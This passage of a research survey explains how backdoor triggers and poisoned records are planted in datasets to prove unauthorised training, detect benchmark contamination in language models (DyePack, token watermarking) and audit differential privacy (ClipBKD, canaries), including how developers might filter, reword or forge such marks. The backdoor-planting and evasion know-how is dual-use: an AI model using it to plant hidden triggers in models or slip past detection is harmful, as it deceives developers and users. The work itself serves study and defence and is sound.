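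Removing all 500 harmless triggered examples left the success rate at 81.1%, so they did not help the trigger work in Review Set questions. They probably taught the model to ignore the trigger in Practice Set questions, which the success rate doesn't measure. Removing 500 clean examples made no difference either, but 3,500 others remained, and many of them could have the same effect. To measure the clean data's influence as a group, a tester would have to remove far more of it, which could also change how well the model answers ordinary questions.

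## Using triggers to show that a dataset was trained on

Many public datasets are free to use in research but not in commercial products, and their publishers can rarely tell whether a company has ignored that condition. Publishers of benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions for comparing models, have a similar problem. If a model has trained on the questions, its score no longer shows how well it would do on new ones. Both kinds of publisher can plant triggers in their data before releasing it and later check whether a suspected model responds to them.

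Publishers and benchmark authors usually have no earlier measurement of the same model to compare with, unlike users who ask a company to delete their data. They also release the marked examples to everyone, so the people they might accuse can study the examples, and honest users train on them too.

### Marking a public dataset

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, proposed releasing datasets with BadNets triggers already in them. They stamped a white square or a black line on 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, and gave all the stamped images the same target label. Networks trained on the marked data lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on unstamped images.

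Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, developed the test further. The owner takes m images that don't belong to the target class and sends each one to the suspected model twice, with and without the trigger. Let P_w be the probability that the model gives to the target label with the trigger, and P_b the probability without it. The owner then calculates

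t = (average of P_w − P_b, minus τ) / (s / √m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, and τ is a margin that the average difference has to exceed, set at 0.2 in the main experiments. This is a paired t-test. With 100 images and a 5% significance level, the owner accuses the developer if t is above about 1.66.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also calculated how well the trigger has to work. If W is the trigger success rate and the model gives the target label a probability below β without the trigger, the test succeeds when

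√(m − 1) × (W − β − τ) > 1.66 × √(W − W²)

With 100 images, a margin of 0.2 and β at 0.05, a success rate of 33% is enough for detection. In experiments on images, text and graphs, the test detected every model trained on marked data, with p-values of 10⁻²³ or less. It flagged none of the models trained on clean data, and wrong triggers did not produce a detection.

Many services return only a label, so for these Li, Zhu and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats the class numbers as quantities even though their order is arbitrary. They advise owners to choose a target label near the middle of the list of classes, because the test can otherwise miss a model that responds to the trigger fairly often. In a later replication, the test failed to detect a network on which the trigger worked 81.0% of the time. Counting how often the trigger produces the target label, as Sommer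 and colleagues do in their deletion test, avoids the problem.

A p-value of 10⁻²³ shows that the model would respond to the trigger on other images too. It doesn't show that the model learned the response from the owner's data, so it is not the probability of a false accusation. A tennis ball used as a trigger would probably pass the same test, because it makes ordinary ImageNet classifiers predict "tennis ball". Comparisons with clean models help rule out such false positives.

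### One contributor's data

Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference via Backdooring*, adapted the idea for a person whose data makes up a small part of a training set. Their test needs only labels. It compares the trigger success rate a over m queries with 1/K, the rate expected by chance with K classes. The contributor claims that the model used their data if

√(m − 1) × (a − 1/K) > t × √(a − a²)

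where t is about 1.70 for 30 queries and a 5% significance level. These are the results for three datasets, the last two of which record the places people visited and the products they bought:

| Dataset | Classes | Marked examples | Rate needed | Rate with the marked data | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 of 50,000 | 23.3% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Location-30 | 30 | 8 of 4,008 | 14.4% | 68.9% | 0.9% |
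| Purchase-100 | 100 | 157 of 157,859 | 10.7% | 87.2% | 0.1% |

The test is less reliable with some triggers and target labels. With one of the other target labels on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 26.6%. At that rate, a contributor who sent 30 queries would fall short of the threshold more than a quarter of the time. A 2-by-2-pixel square didn't work at all as a trigger.

*Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) describes a clean-label version of the test. The owner can make the trigger stronger in the test queries than in the training data, because developers inspect queries less often.

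The formula understates the risk of false accusations because it treats the 30 answers as independent. Suppose a clean model happens to answer "cat" whenever an image contains a white square. If the contributor also chose "cat" as the target, nearly all 30 queries will count as hits. With ten classes and a randomly chosen target, this could happen to one contributor in ten, and sending more queries wouldn't help.

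### Several triggers in one benchmark

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, solve this problem by counting triggers instead of answers. They named the method after the packs of dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. It works as follows:

1. The benchmark's author writes B trigger phrases, such as "Find the hidden gem!"
2. For each phrase, the author draws one of the K possible answers at random as its target.
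3. The author adds each phrase to a group of questions and lists its target as their correct answer.
4. The author mixes these with the real questions and releases them all.
5. To test a model, the author asks it the marked questions and notes its most common answer for each phrase.
6. The author counts the phrases for which this answer is the target.

The author needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities or parameters.

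To find the false accusation rate, consider a model that never trained on the benchmark. It may have strong habits, such as choosing "A" whenever a question mentions intuition. But its most common answer to each phrase can't depend on the author's random draws, so each target matches with probability 1/K. The draws are also independent of each other, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution:

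P(at least r matches) = sum from i = r to B of C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ

With eight triggers and ten possible answers, the chance of at least seven matches has two parts:

exactly seven: 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 = 0.00000072

all eight: 0.1⁸ = 0.00000001

The total is 7.3 in ten million, which the author can calculate without training a clean model. If the author tested 1,000 clean models and accused any with at least seven matches, the chance of even one false accusation would be at most 0.073%.

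### What DyePack detected

Cheng and colleagues used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro with ten options and Big-Bench-Hard with seven, and replaced a tenth of the questions with marked ones. They also marked Alpaca, a set of instructions with free-text answers. They fine-tuned five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for one epoch on each dataset. In a harder test, they mixed 1,500 examples from MMLU-Pro with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard and looked only for the MMLU-Pro triggers. The table gives the number of matches out of eight:

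| Model trained on the test set | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench-Hard | Alpaca | MMLU-Pro in mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

No model matched more than one trigger before this training. The false accusation rate worked out above is for Llama-3.1-8B's seven matches on MMLU-Pro, and the paper gives the same rate. However, the paper wrongly gives the chance of four or more matches out of eight on Alpaca as 5.02%, when the formula gives 0.50%.

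The 0.127% rate in the abstract for Alpaca comes from an experiment with six triggers. Llama-2 matched four of them, as it did with eight triggers, and four out of six is stronger evidence. But an author has to choose the number of triggers before release, so reporting the best result from several trigger counts makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

Free-text answers have no fixed list of options, so Cheng and colleagues sorted them into ten groups by their opening words. Nine groups were for set phrases, such as "That is such a good question!", and the tenth held everything else. The binomial calculation works for any grouping of this kind. However, a model could learn the facts in a marked answer without copying its opening, and the test would then fail to detect the training. The models answered the multiple-choice questions without first writing out their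 reasoning, so the experiments don't show whether a model that reasons at length would still choose the target.

Detection also depends on how many marked questions the model sees. If a tenth of the 1,500 MMLU-Pro examples carried triggers, each of the eight triggers appeared in only about 19. That was mostly enough in a short fine-tuning run, but Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant a trigger reliably during pretraining. Cheng and colleagues lacked the compute to test contamination at that scale. They found that small benchmarks generally do better with fewer triggers.

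### Filtering and rewording

A developer who wants to cheat can try to remove the marked questions. Most of them have wrong answers, so the developer could discard any question on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the answer key. Rewording every question could also delete the trigger phrases while keeping the content. Cheng and colleagues tested neither approach. They acknowledge that developers may be able to defeat the triggers, but argue that the extra work would deter some of them. The method is better suited to accidental contamination, where nobody is trying to remove the marks.

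Image owners face the same difficulty. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for marked CIFAR-10 images by their unusual high-frequency patterns. Detection accuracy was 90.2% for BadNets triggers and at least 99.1% for five other kinds. The BadNets figure may mean little, because only 10% of the images carried a mark. If the accuracy covers the whole training set, a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%.

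Research on these marks often assumes a less careful developer. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026), which considers image encoders trained by contrastive learning, describes the developer as typically unaware that the data contains marks.

Developers can also erase a mark unintentionally. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) removed unknown backdoors from language models by teaching them extra data and then making them unlearn it. Unlearning by gradient ascent also destroyed a backdoor that served as a mark of the model's owner, though this mark protected a model instead of a dataset. *State Backdoor* (2026), which marks training data for robots, reports that its marks gradually faded during further fine-tuning.

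### Triggers found after training

The accused developer can also dispute who planted the trigger. In a scenario studied by Li, Liu and colleagues, the developer finds the marked images in the public dataset and trains a clean network on the rest. The developer then uses a small generator to find a new pattern that looks different from the owner's but makes the suspected network give the same target label. The clean network must still classify images with the new pattern correctly.

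The forged patterns worked on 86.9% to 100% of images, compared with 81.0% to 100% for the owners' triggers. They also did about as well in the t-test. The developer could therefore present a forged pattern as their own mark. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that a test of the model's responses can't settle a copyright dispute by itself.

The forged pattern works on the suspected network but not on the clean one, which suggests that the suspected network did learn from the marked data. The forgery also doesn't explain why the owner's trigger works, so it doesn't make the developer look innocent. The developer can still challenge the owner's claim to have chosen the trigger first, and most publishers keep no record that would prove it.

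The same weakness affects DyePack. Anyone can query a finished model, write down its most common answer to each of eight phrases, and claim to have drawn those answers in advance. All eight will match. The binomial calculation is valid only if the author fixed the targets before seeing the model's answers.

Li, Liu and colleagues suggest registering a hash of the mark before release. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. For DyePack, the author would need to add secret random text to the file. Otherwise, someone who knew the phrases could find the targets by trying all 100 million combinations.

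A hash proves when the author chose the targets but not that the choice was random. A dishonest author could first check which answers existing models prefer for each phrase and register those as the targets. To prevent this, the author could publish a hash of the marked questions first and then derive the targets from the results of a later public lottery.

### Harm to honest users

People who use a marked dataset with permission also get models with a backdoor. Anyone who discovers the trigger can make those models give the target label. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tried to reduce this risk by giving each marked image a random label, as in the random-target attack in the BadNets paper. The model still misclassifies images with the trigger, but an attacker can't choose which wrong label it gives.

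The owner uses a paired t-test to check whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label by more than 0.25. The p-values for models trained on the marked data were 10⁻³⁶ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁻¹⁰ on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Li, Bai and colleagues also made a version that keeps the correct labels and alters the images instead. Its p-value on ImageNet was 0.0032.

The wide margin is necessary because, in one control, a trigger that was not in the training data lowered the correct label's probability by 0.19.

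Li, Bai and colleagues call their marks harmless, but the marks reduced clean accuracy more than BadNets triggers did:

| Mark on 10% of the images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53% | 67.30% |
| BadNets trigger | 91.52% | 65.64% |
| Untargeted, random labels | 90.59% | 62.60% |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 86.99% | 59.64% |

An unpredictable error can also be dangerous. A car that misreads a stop sign may not stop, whatever it mistakes the sign for. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about robots, because a trigger may change what the robot does.

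The released answer key for a DyePack benchmark is partly wrong, which is a problem for honest users. Suppose a tenth of the questions have triggers and each question has ten options. A randomly chosen target answer will be correct for about a tenth of the questions with triggers, so a perfect model would score about 91% on the full release. The benchmark's author can leave out the questions with triggers when scoring models, but publishing a list of them would also tell cheaters which ones to delete.

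### Marks that plant no wrong answer

Owners can avoid these harms by marking data without teaching the model any wrong answers. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) proposed one such method in *Radioactive data*. For each class, the owner picks a random direction u in the feature space of an existing network, then changes the pixels of that class's images almost invisibly so that their features shift along u. The labels stay correct. A network trained on the images learns a weight vector w for each class, and the shift tends to turn w slightly towards u.

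The test measures the cosine similarity of w and u. If the network didn't train on the marked images, u is a random direction relative to w, so in d dimensions their similarity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d. With 512 features, the standard deviation is about 0.044, so a similarity of 0.1 for one class would be only weak evidence. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, each with its own direction. In a simple average over all the classes, a similarity of about 0.005 would give a p-value near 10⁻⁴. Sablayrolles and colleagues instead combined the classes' p-values. They reached p-values below 10⁻⁴ when only 1% of the training images carried a mark, and accuracy changed by no more than about 0.1 percentage points.

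This test requires the network's weights, and the owner has to align the new network's features with those of the network used for marking, because the two may represent the same images differently. An owner who can see only the outputs can check whether the loss is lower on marked images than on unmarked versions of them, but this still requires probabilities, not just labels. Developers may also be able to remove the marks. *Mendata* (2023) describes a method that aims to alter the training images until the test no longer gives a significant result.

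In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) hide a statistical pattern in the wording of benchmark questions. A language model rephrases each question. For each token, a secret key and the previous two tokens select half the vocabulary as "green", and the model slightly favours green tokens. The questions keep their meaning and correct answers.

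To test a suspected model, the tester feeds it the rephrased questions and records the token to which it assigns the highest probability at each position. A model that was not trained on the questions should pick green tokens about half the time. If the tester scores 5,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the green count is √5,000 / 2, or about 35, so 2,610 green tokens would give a p-value of about 0.001. The tester counts each combination of context and predicted token only once, because repeated phrases would otherwise make the evidence look stronger than it is.

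Sander and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and mixed the benchmarks into the training data of some. The test gave a p-value of about 0.001 for a model whose contamination had raised its accuracy on one benchmark by five percentage points. P-values were near 0.5 for models that had not trained on the benchmarks. Unlike DyePack's experiments, this one covers pretraining. However, the test needs the model's predictions for every token of the question, so the developer of a closed model would have to run it. The p-value is the probability of a count at least this high if the model is uncontaminated. Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated.

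An owner can also insert unique text, such as a random string of characters. They generate 1,000 similar strings, publish one at random with the data, and later compare the model's loss on all of them. If the model never saw the data, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The string teaches the model nothing false about the task, but the owner needs access to the model's probabilities. A developer who filters out meaningless or repeated text may remove the string. As the *Hubble* experiments showed, the number of copies of the string needed depends on how much other data the developer uses.

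## Using poisoned records to measure privacy leakage

A hospital that trains a model on patient records may want to promise that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, makes this promise precise by requiring that one record change the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. Poisoned records can test whether a training procedure stays within that limit, because a tester can design them to change the model as much as possible.

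### A limit on one record's influence

Let A be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are the same except that one contains an extra record. A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes O,

P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in O)

An outcome could be "the model labels this image as a 7". With ε at 0, no record has any influence. With ε at 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely. With ε at 1, it can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and with ε at 8, almost 3,000 times as likely. Most guarantees for neural networks also add a small number δ, such as 0.00001, to the right-hand side, which allows exceptions for very rare outcomes. The derivation below leaves out δ.

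Differential privacy and Feldman and Zhang's definition of influence both compare training with and without a particular record. Influence makes this comparison for one example and one answer, while differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, record and outcome, including ones that would never occur in practice.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it calculates a separate gradient for each record in the batch and shortens, or "clips", any gradient longer than a limit C. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. Clipping limits how much one record can change the parameters, and the noise hides that record's effect. A proof gives an upper limit on ε based on the amount of noise, the number of steps and the batch size.

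The noise that DP-SGD adds lowers a model's accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60% with ε near 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Developers therefore often accept a large ε and hope that the true privacy loss is much smaller than the proven limit.

### Deriving a lower bound

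The guarantee extends to groups of records. If k records are changed one at a time, each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so all k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). If k poisoned records visibly change the model, ε can't be very small.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this to measure ε from below. They trained many models on a clean dataset and many on a version in which poisoned records replaced k of the originals. (Their definition of ε counts a replacement as one change.) A test then labels each model "poisoned" or "clean", for example by checking its response to a trigger. Let p₁ be the probability that the test labels a poisoned model "poisoned", and p₀ the probability that it labels a clean model "poisoned". Group privacy applies to both of the test's answers:

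p₁ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀

1 − p₀ ≤ e^(kε) × (1 − p₁)

The test's balanced accuracy a is its average accuracy on the two kinds of model, (p₁ + 1 − p₀) / 2. Adding the two inequalities gives 2a ≤ e^(kε) × 2(1 − a), and therefore

ε ≥ ln(a / (1 − a)) / k

If a test with four poisoned records reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.9, then ε is at least ln(9) / 4, or about 0.55. That result would contradict a developer's promise of an ε of 0.5.

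Dividing by k makes attacks with many poisoned records useless for measuring privacy leakage. The BadNets attack on handwritten digits used more than 6,000 poisoned images, so even a nearly perfect test would show only that ε is greater than about 0.001.

Jagielski and colleagues get a slightly stronger bound by using the larger of the ratios p₁/p₀ and (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁) instead of the accuracy. Suppose k is 1, p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.4. The balanced accuracy is 0.7, which gives a bound of 0.85. The larger ratio is (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8) = 3, which gives a bound of ln(3), or 1.10.

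### What the confidence interval costs

p₁ and p₀ have to be estimated from counts, and each training run adds only one result. Jagielski and colleagues therefore use the lowest p₁ and the highest p₀ compatible with their counts at 99% confidence.

In the example with four poisoned records, suppose the test correctly identifies 450 of 500 poisoned models and 450 of 500 clean ones. The cautious estimates are about 0.86 for p₁ and 0.14 for p₀, which lowers the bound from 0.55 to about 0.45. With only 50 models of each kind and the same accuracy, the bound would be about 0.26.

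Even if the test makes no mistakes on 500 models of each kind, the bound is only 4.54 / k, because the test might still fail on about 1% of future models. Each bound required training 2,000 models, 1,000 to choose the test's threshold and a separate 1,000 to run the test.

### Why clipping defeats an ordinary trigger

Jagielski and colleagues first tried a BadNets trigger, a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, it never gave a lower bound on ε above 0.11. Training used clipping but no noise, so ε had no proven upper limit.

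The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression, where an image changes the weights much as it does in the simplified digit reader. The change is larger when the label is surprising, so a few mislabelled images can normally change the model a lot. Clipping removes this advantage by shortening their gradients.

Clipping keeps the gradient's direction, but most of the gradient is little help in detecting the poisoned record. Suppose a poisoned digit has 99 bright pixels in its pen strokes and one in the corner, all equally bright. If clipping shortens the gradient to a length of 1, the component for the corner pixel's weight is 1/√100 = 0.1. The other components are for weights that ordinary digits also change, where the effect of one more digit is hard to notice.

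The researchers' own attack, ClipBKD, puts the whole push where it shows. It has three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the training inputs vary least, using a singular value decomposition.
2. Use that direction as the poisoned input, scaled to about the size of an ordinary record.
3. Give it the label that the model considers least likely, and insert k identical copies.

The poisoned input doesn't need to look like a picture of anything. Ordinary records hardly move the model in the direction of the poisoned input, so its gradient leaves a recognisable trace even after clipping. But DP-SGD adds equally strong noise in every direction, which hides part of this trace.

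### Bounds from 2020

Jagielski and colleagues used three datasets. From Fashion-MNIST they took 6,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers, and from CIFAR-10 they took 10,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. The third was 10,000 shopping histories from Purchase-100. They trained a logistic regression and a small two-layer network on each. These are ClipBKD's results for the two-layer network on two of the datasets, with a clipping limit of 1:

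| Proven upper limit on ε | Fashion-MNIST, same starting parameters | Fashion-MNIST, random starting parameters | Purchase-100, random starting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| None (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 | 3.08 |

Each figure in the table is the best of four attempts, which used 1, 2, 4 and 8 poisoned records respectively. The 99% confidence applies to a single attempt, so the chance that a figure is too high could be as much as 4%.

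On Fashion-MNIST, ClipBKD's bounds were on average 3.84 times those of the BadNets trigger. On CIFAR-10, where the researchers trained only the layers on top of an existing network, the trigger never gave a bound above zero. ClipBKD also gave higher bounds than membership inference on ordinary records for every dataset and model. In one comparison on Purchase-100, where the proven limit was 4, membership inference gave a bound of 0.04 and ClipBKD gave 0.46.

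For Fashion-MNIST with the same starting parameters and a proven limit of 8, the true ε lies between 1.85 and 8. Earlier mathematical work lowered the proven limits by a factor of more than 1,000, and these results rule out another improvement of that size.

Random starting parameters make the models differ even without the poison, which hides the poison's effect. The proof for DP-SGD does not account for this protection, because it has to hold for any starting parameters.

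### Choosing the worst starting parameters

In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) first trained a network without differential privacy on similar data, then used its parameters as the starting point for DP-SGD. Because the network already fits ordinary images, their gradients are small, and a single odd record stands out. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used a blank image as the odd record, rather than an image with a backdoor trigger, and measured only its loss in the finished model.

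With a proven limit of 10, the measured leakage was 7.21 on 1,000 MNIST digits and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On 30,000 digits, it was 6.48, compared with 3.41 for a fixed but randomly chosen starting point. With stronger noise, which lowered the proven limit to 1, the method measured only 0.08 on the 30,000 digits.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2020. Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained 100 models of each kind per audit, and with so few, the ratio method could not give a bound above about 3.5 at 95% confidence. They instead assume that telling the two kinds of model apart is like telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart:

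μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If both error rates are 10%, μ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. With δ at 0.00001, this corresponds to an ε of about 13.6, while the ratio method gives ln(9), or about 2.2, for the same error rates. The difference comes from rare outcomes. If the curves have this shape, a very strict test would almost never flag a clean model but would still flag some poisoned ones, and the ratio between the two rates would be huge.

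The assumption is reasonable for their version of DP-SGD, which uses every record at every step. But they chose the test's threshold on the same models they measured, so 7.21 is an estimate, not a strict lower bound. When they trained only the last layer of a network, their highest estimate was 1.37, above the proven limit of 1. They attribute the excess to random variation.

### Auditing with a single training run

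Training a large model hundreds of times takes too much compute. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, instead use many test records, called canaries, in a single run. They flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, then train the model once. They then use the model to guess the result of each flip, and can skip canaries they are unsure about.

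If the procedure is ε-differentially private, the number of correct guesses is unlikely to be much higher than if each guess were right with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Suppose 800 of 1,000 guesses are right. Without a correction for chance, ε would be at least ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. At 95% confidence the bound is about 1.16, ignoring δ. The bound is not divided by 1,000 because each canary has its own coin flip and is therefore a separate small experiment.

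Steinke and colleagues measured an ε of at least 1.8 on CIFAR-10, where the proven upper limit was 4. This measurement used the model's parameters from every training step, which outsiders rarely see. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) proved in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that a single run can miss leakage even with the best possible canaries and guesses. In one example, a procedure reveals only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Adding or removing one canary always changes the answer, so no finite ε holds. But someone who doesn't know which other canaries are included learns nothing about any one canary, and guesses right half the time. The paper calls this problem interference. It also affects DP-SGD, which adds the gradients of many records together.

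Newer methods get more information from the same run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises the canaries and reports higher bounds than with random or mislabelled images, though less consistently when the proven limit is 1. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the strength of each canary's signal instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess.

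### Audits of language models

Some audits of language models use tokens that never occur in the ordinary training text, much as the first BadNets trigger used a pixel that is always dark in ordinary images. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) audited Google's Gemma 2 using tokens missing from a set of conversations. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) added new tokens to GPT-2 and fine-tuned it on emails from the energy company Enron.

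Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used Gemma 3 to write the canaries. They prompted it for plausible Enron emails but made its word choice unusually random, so that the emails would be odd but still learnable. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 on real Enron emails and half of the 6,000 canaries, and compared how much more probable each canary had become.

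In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters using clipping and very little noise. All the older kinds of canary gave a μ below 1.35, the level at which an attacker could identify 75% of the included canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the others as included. Only the new canaries gave a higher value. An auditor with just the older ones could have concluded that this amount of noise was enough. The values of μ are estimates, and most of the paper's other experiments used models trained without differential privacy.

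Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether it is safe to keep a model private and release only text it writes. They trained a second model on 100,000 emails written by the first and looked for the original canaries in the second. The signal was weaker but still clear, and the second model could complete the text of some canaries.

### What high and low bounds prove

A valid lower bound on ε proves, at its stated confidence, that the training procedure doesn't satisfy differential privacy with any smaller ε. If the bound exceeds the proven upper limit, the proof or the code contains a mistake. According to Annamalai and De Cristofaro, people have found such bugs in several DP-SGD implementations.

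The bound applies to the most exposed record the auditor could construct, and ordinary records may be much safer. ClipBKD's input doesn't look like any real item of clothing, so a bound of 1.85 doesn't mean that an attacker could detect a typical picture of a T-shirt in the training data equally well.

A low bound proves much less, because it may only mean the auditor used the wrong poison, too few models or a weak test. In the 2020 Fashion-MNIST results, the audit measured a bound of only 0.42 for models trained without noise from random starting parameters, even though such training has no proven privacy limit. Mitchell and colleagues call a low result necessary but often insufficient for considering a model private.

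Modi and colleagues show that the measured leakage can easily change while the proven limit stays the same. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly discards the records with the largest gradients in each class, up to about a tenth of the data. With a proven limit of 10, the filter reduced the ClipBKD result from 3.46 to 0 on MNIST and from 2.93 to 0 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They leave open whether the filter made training more private or just removed the kind of record current audits rely on.

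Another of their experiments showed that the filter can increase measured leakage. They simulated an attacker who knows the filter's settings and can choose gradients directly, which is usually impossible in practice. The attacker adds two groups of canaries that push the model in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. The filter discards one group, which exposes the other. On MNIST, the measured ε for the canaries as a group was 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it. The researchers couldn't reproduce this attack with real inputs.
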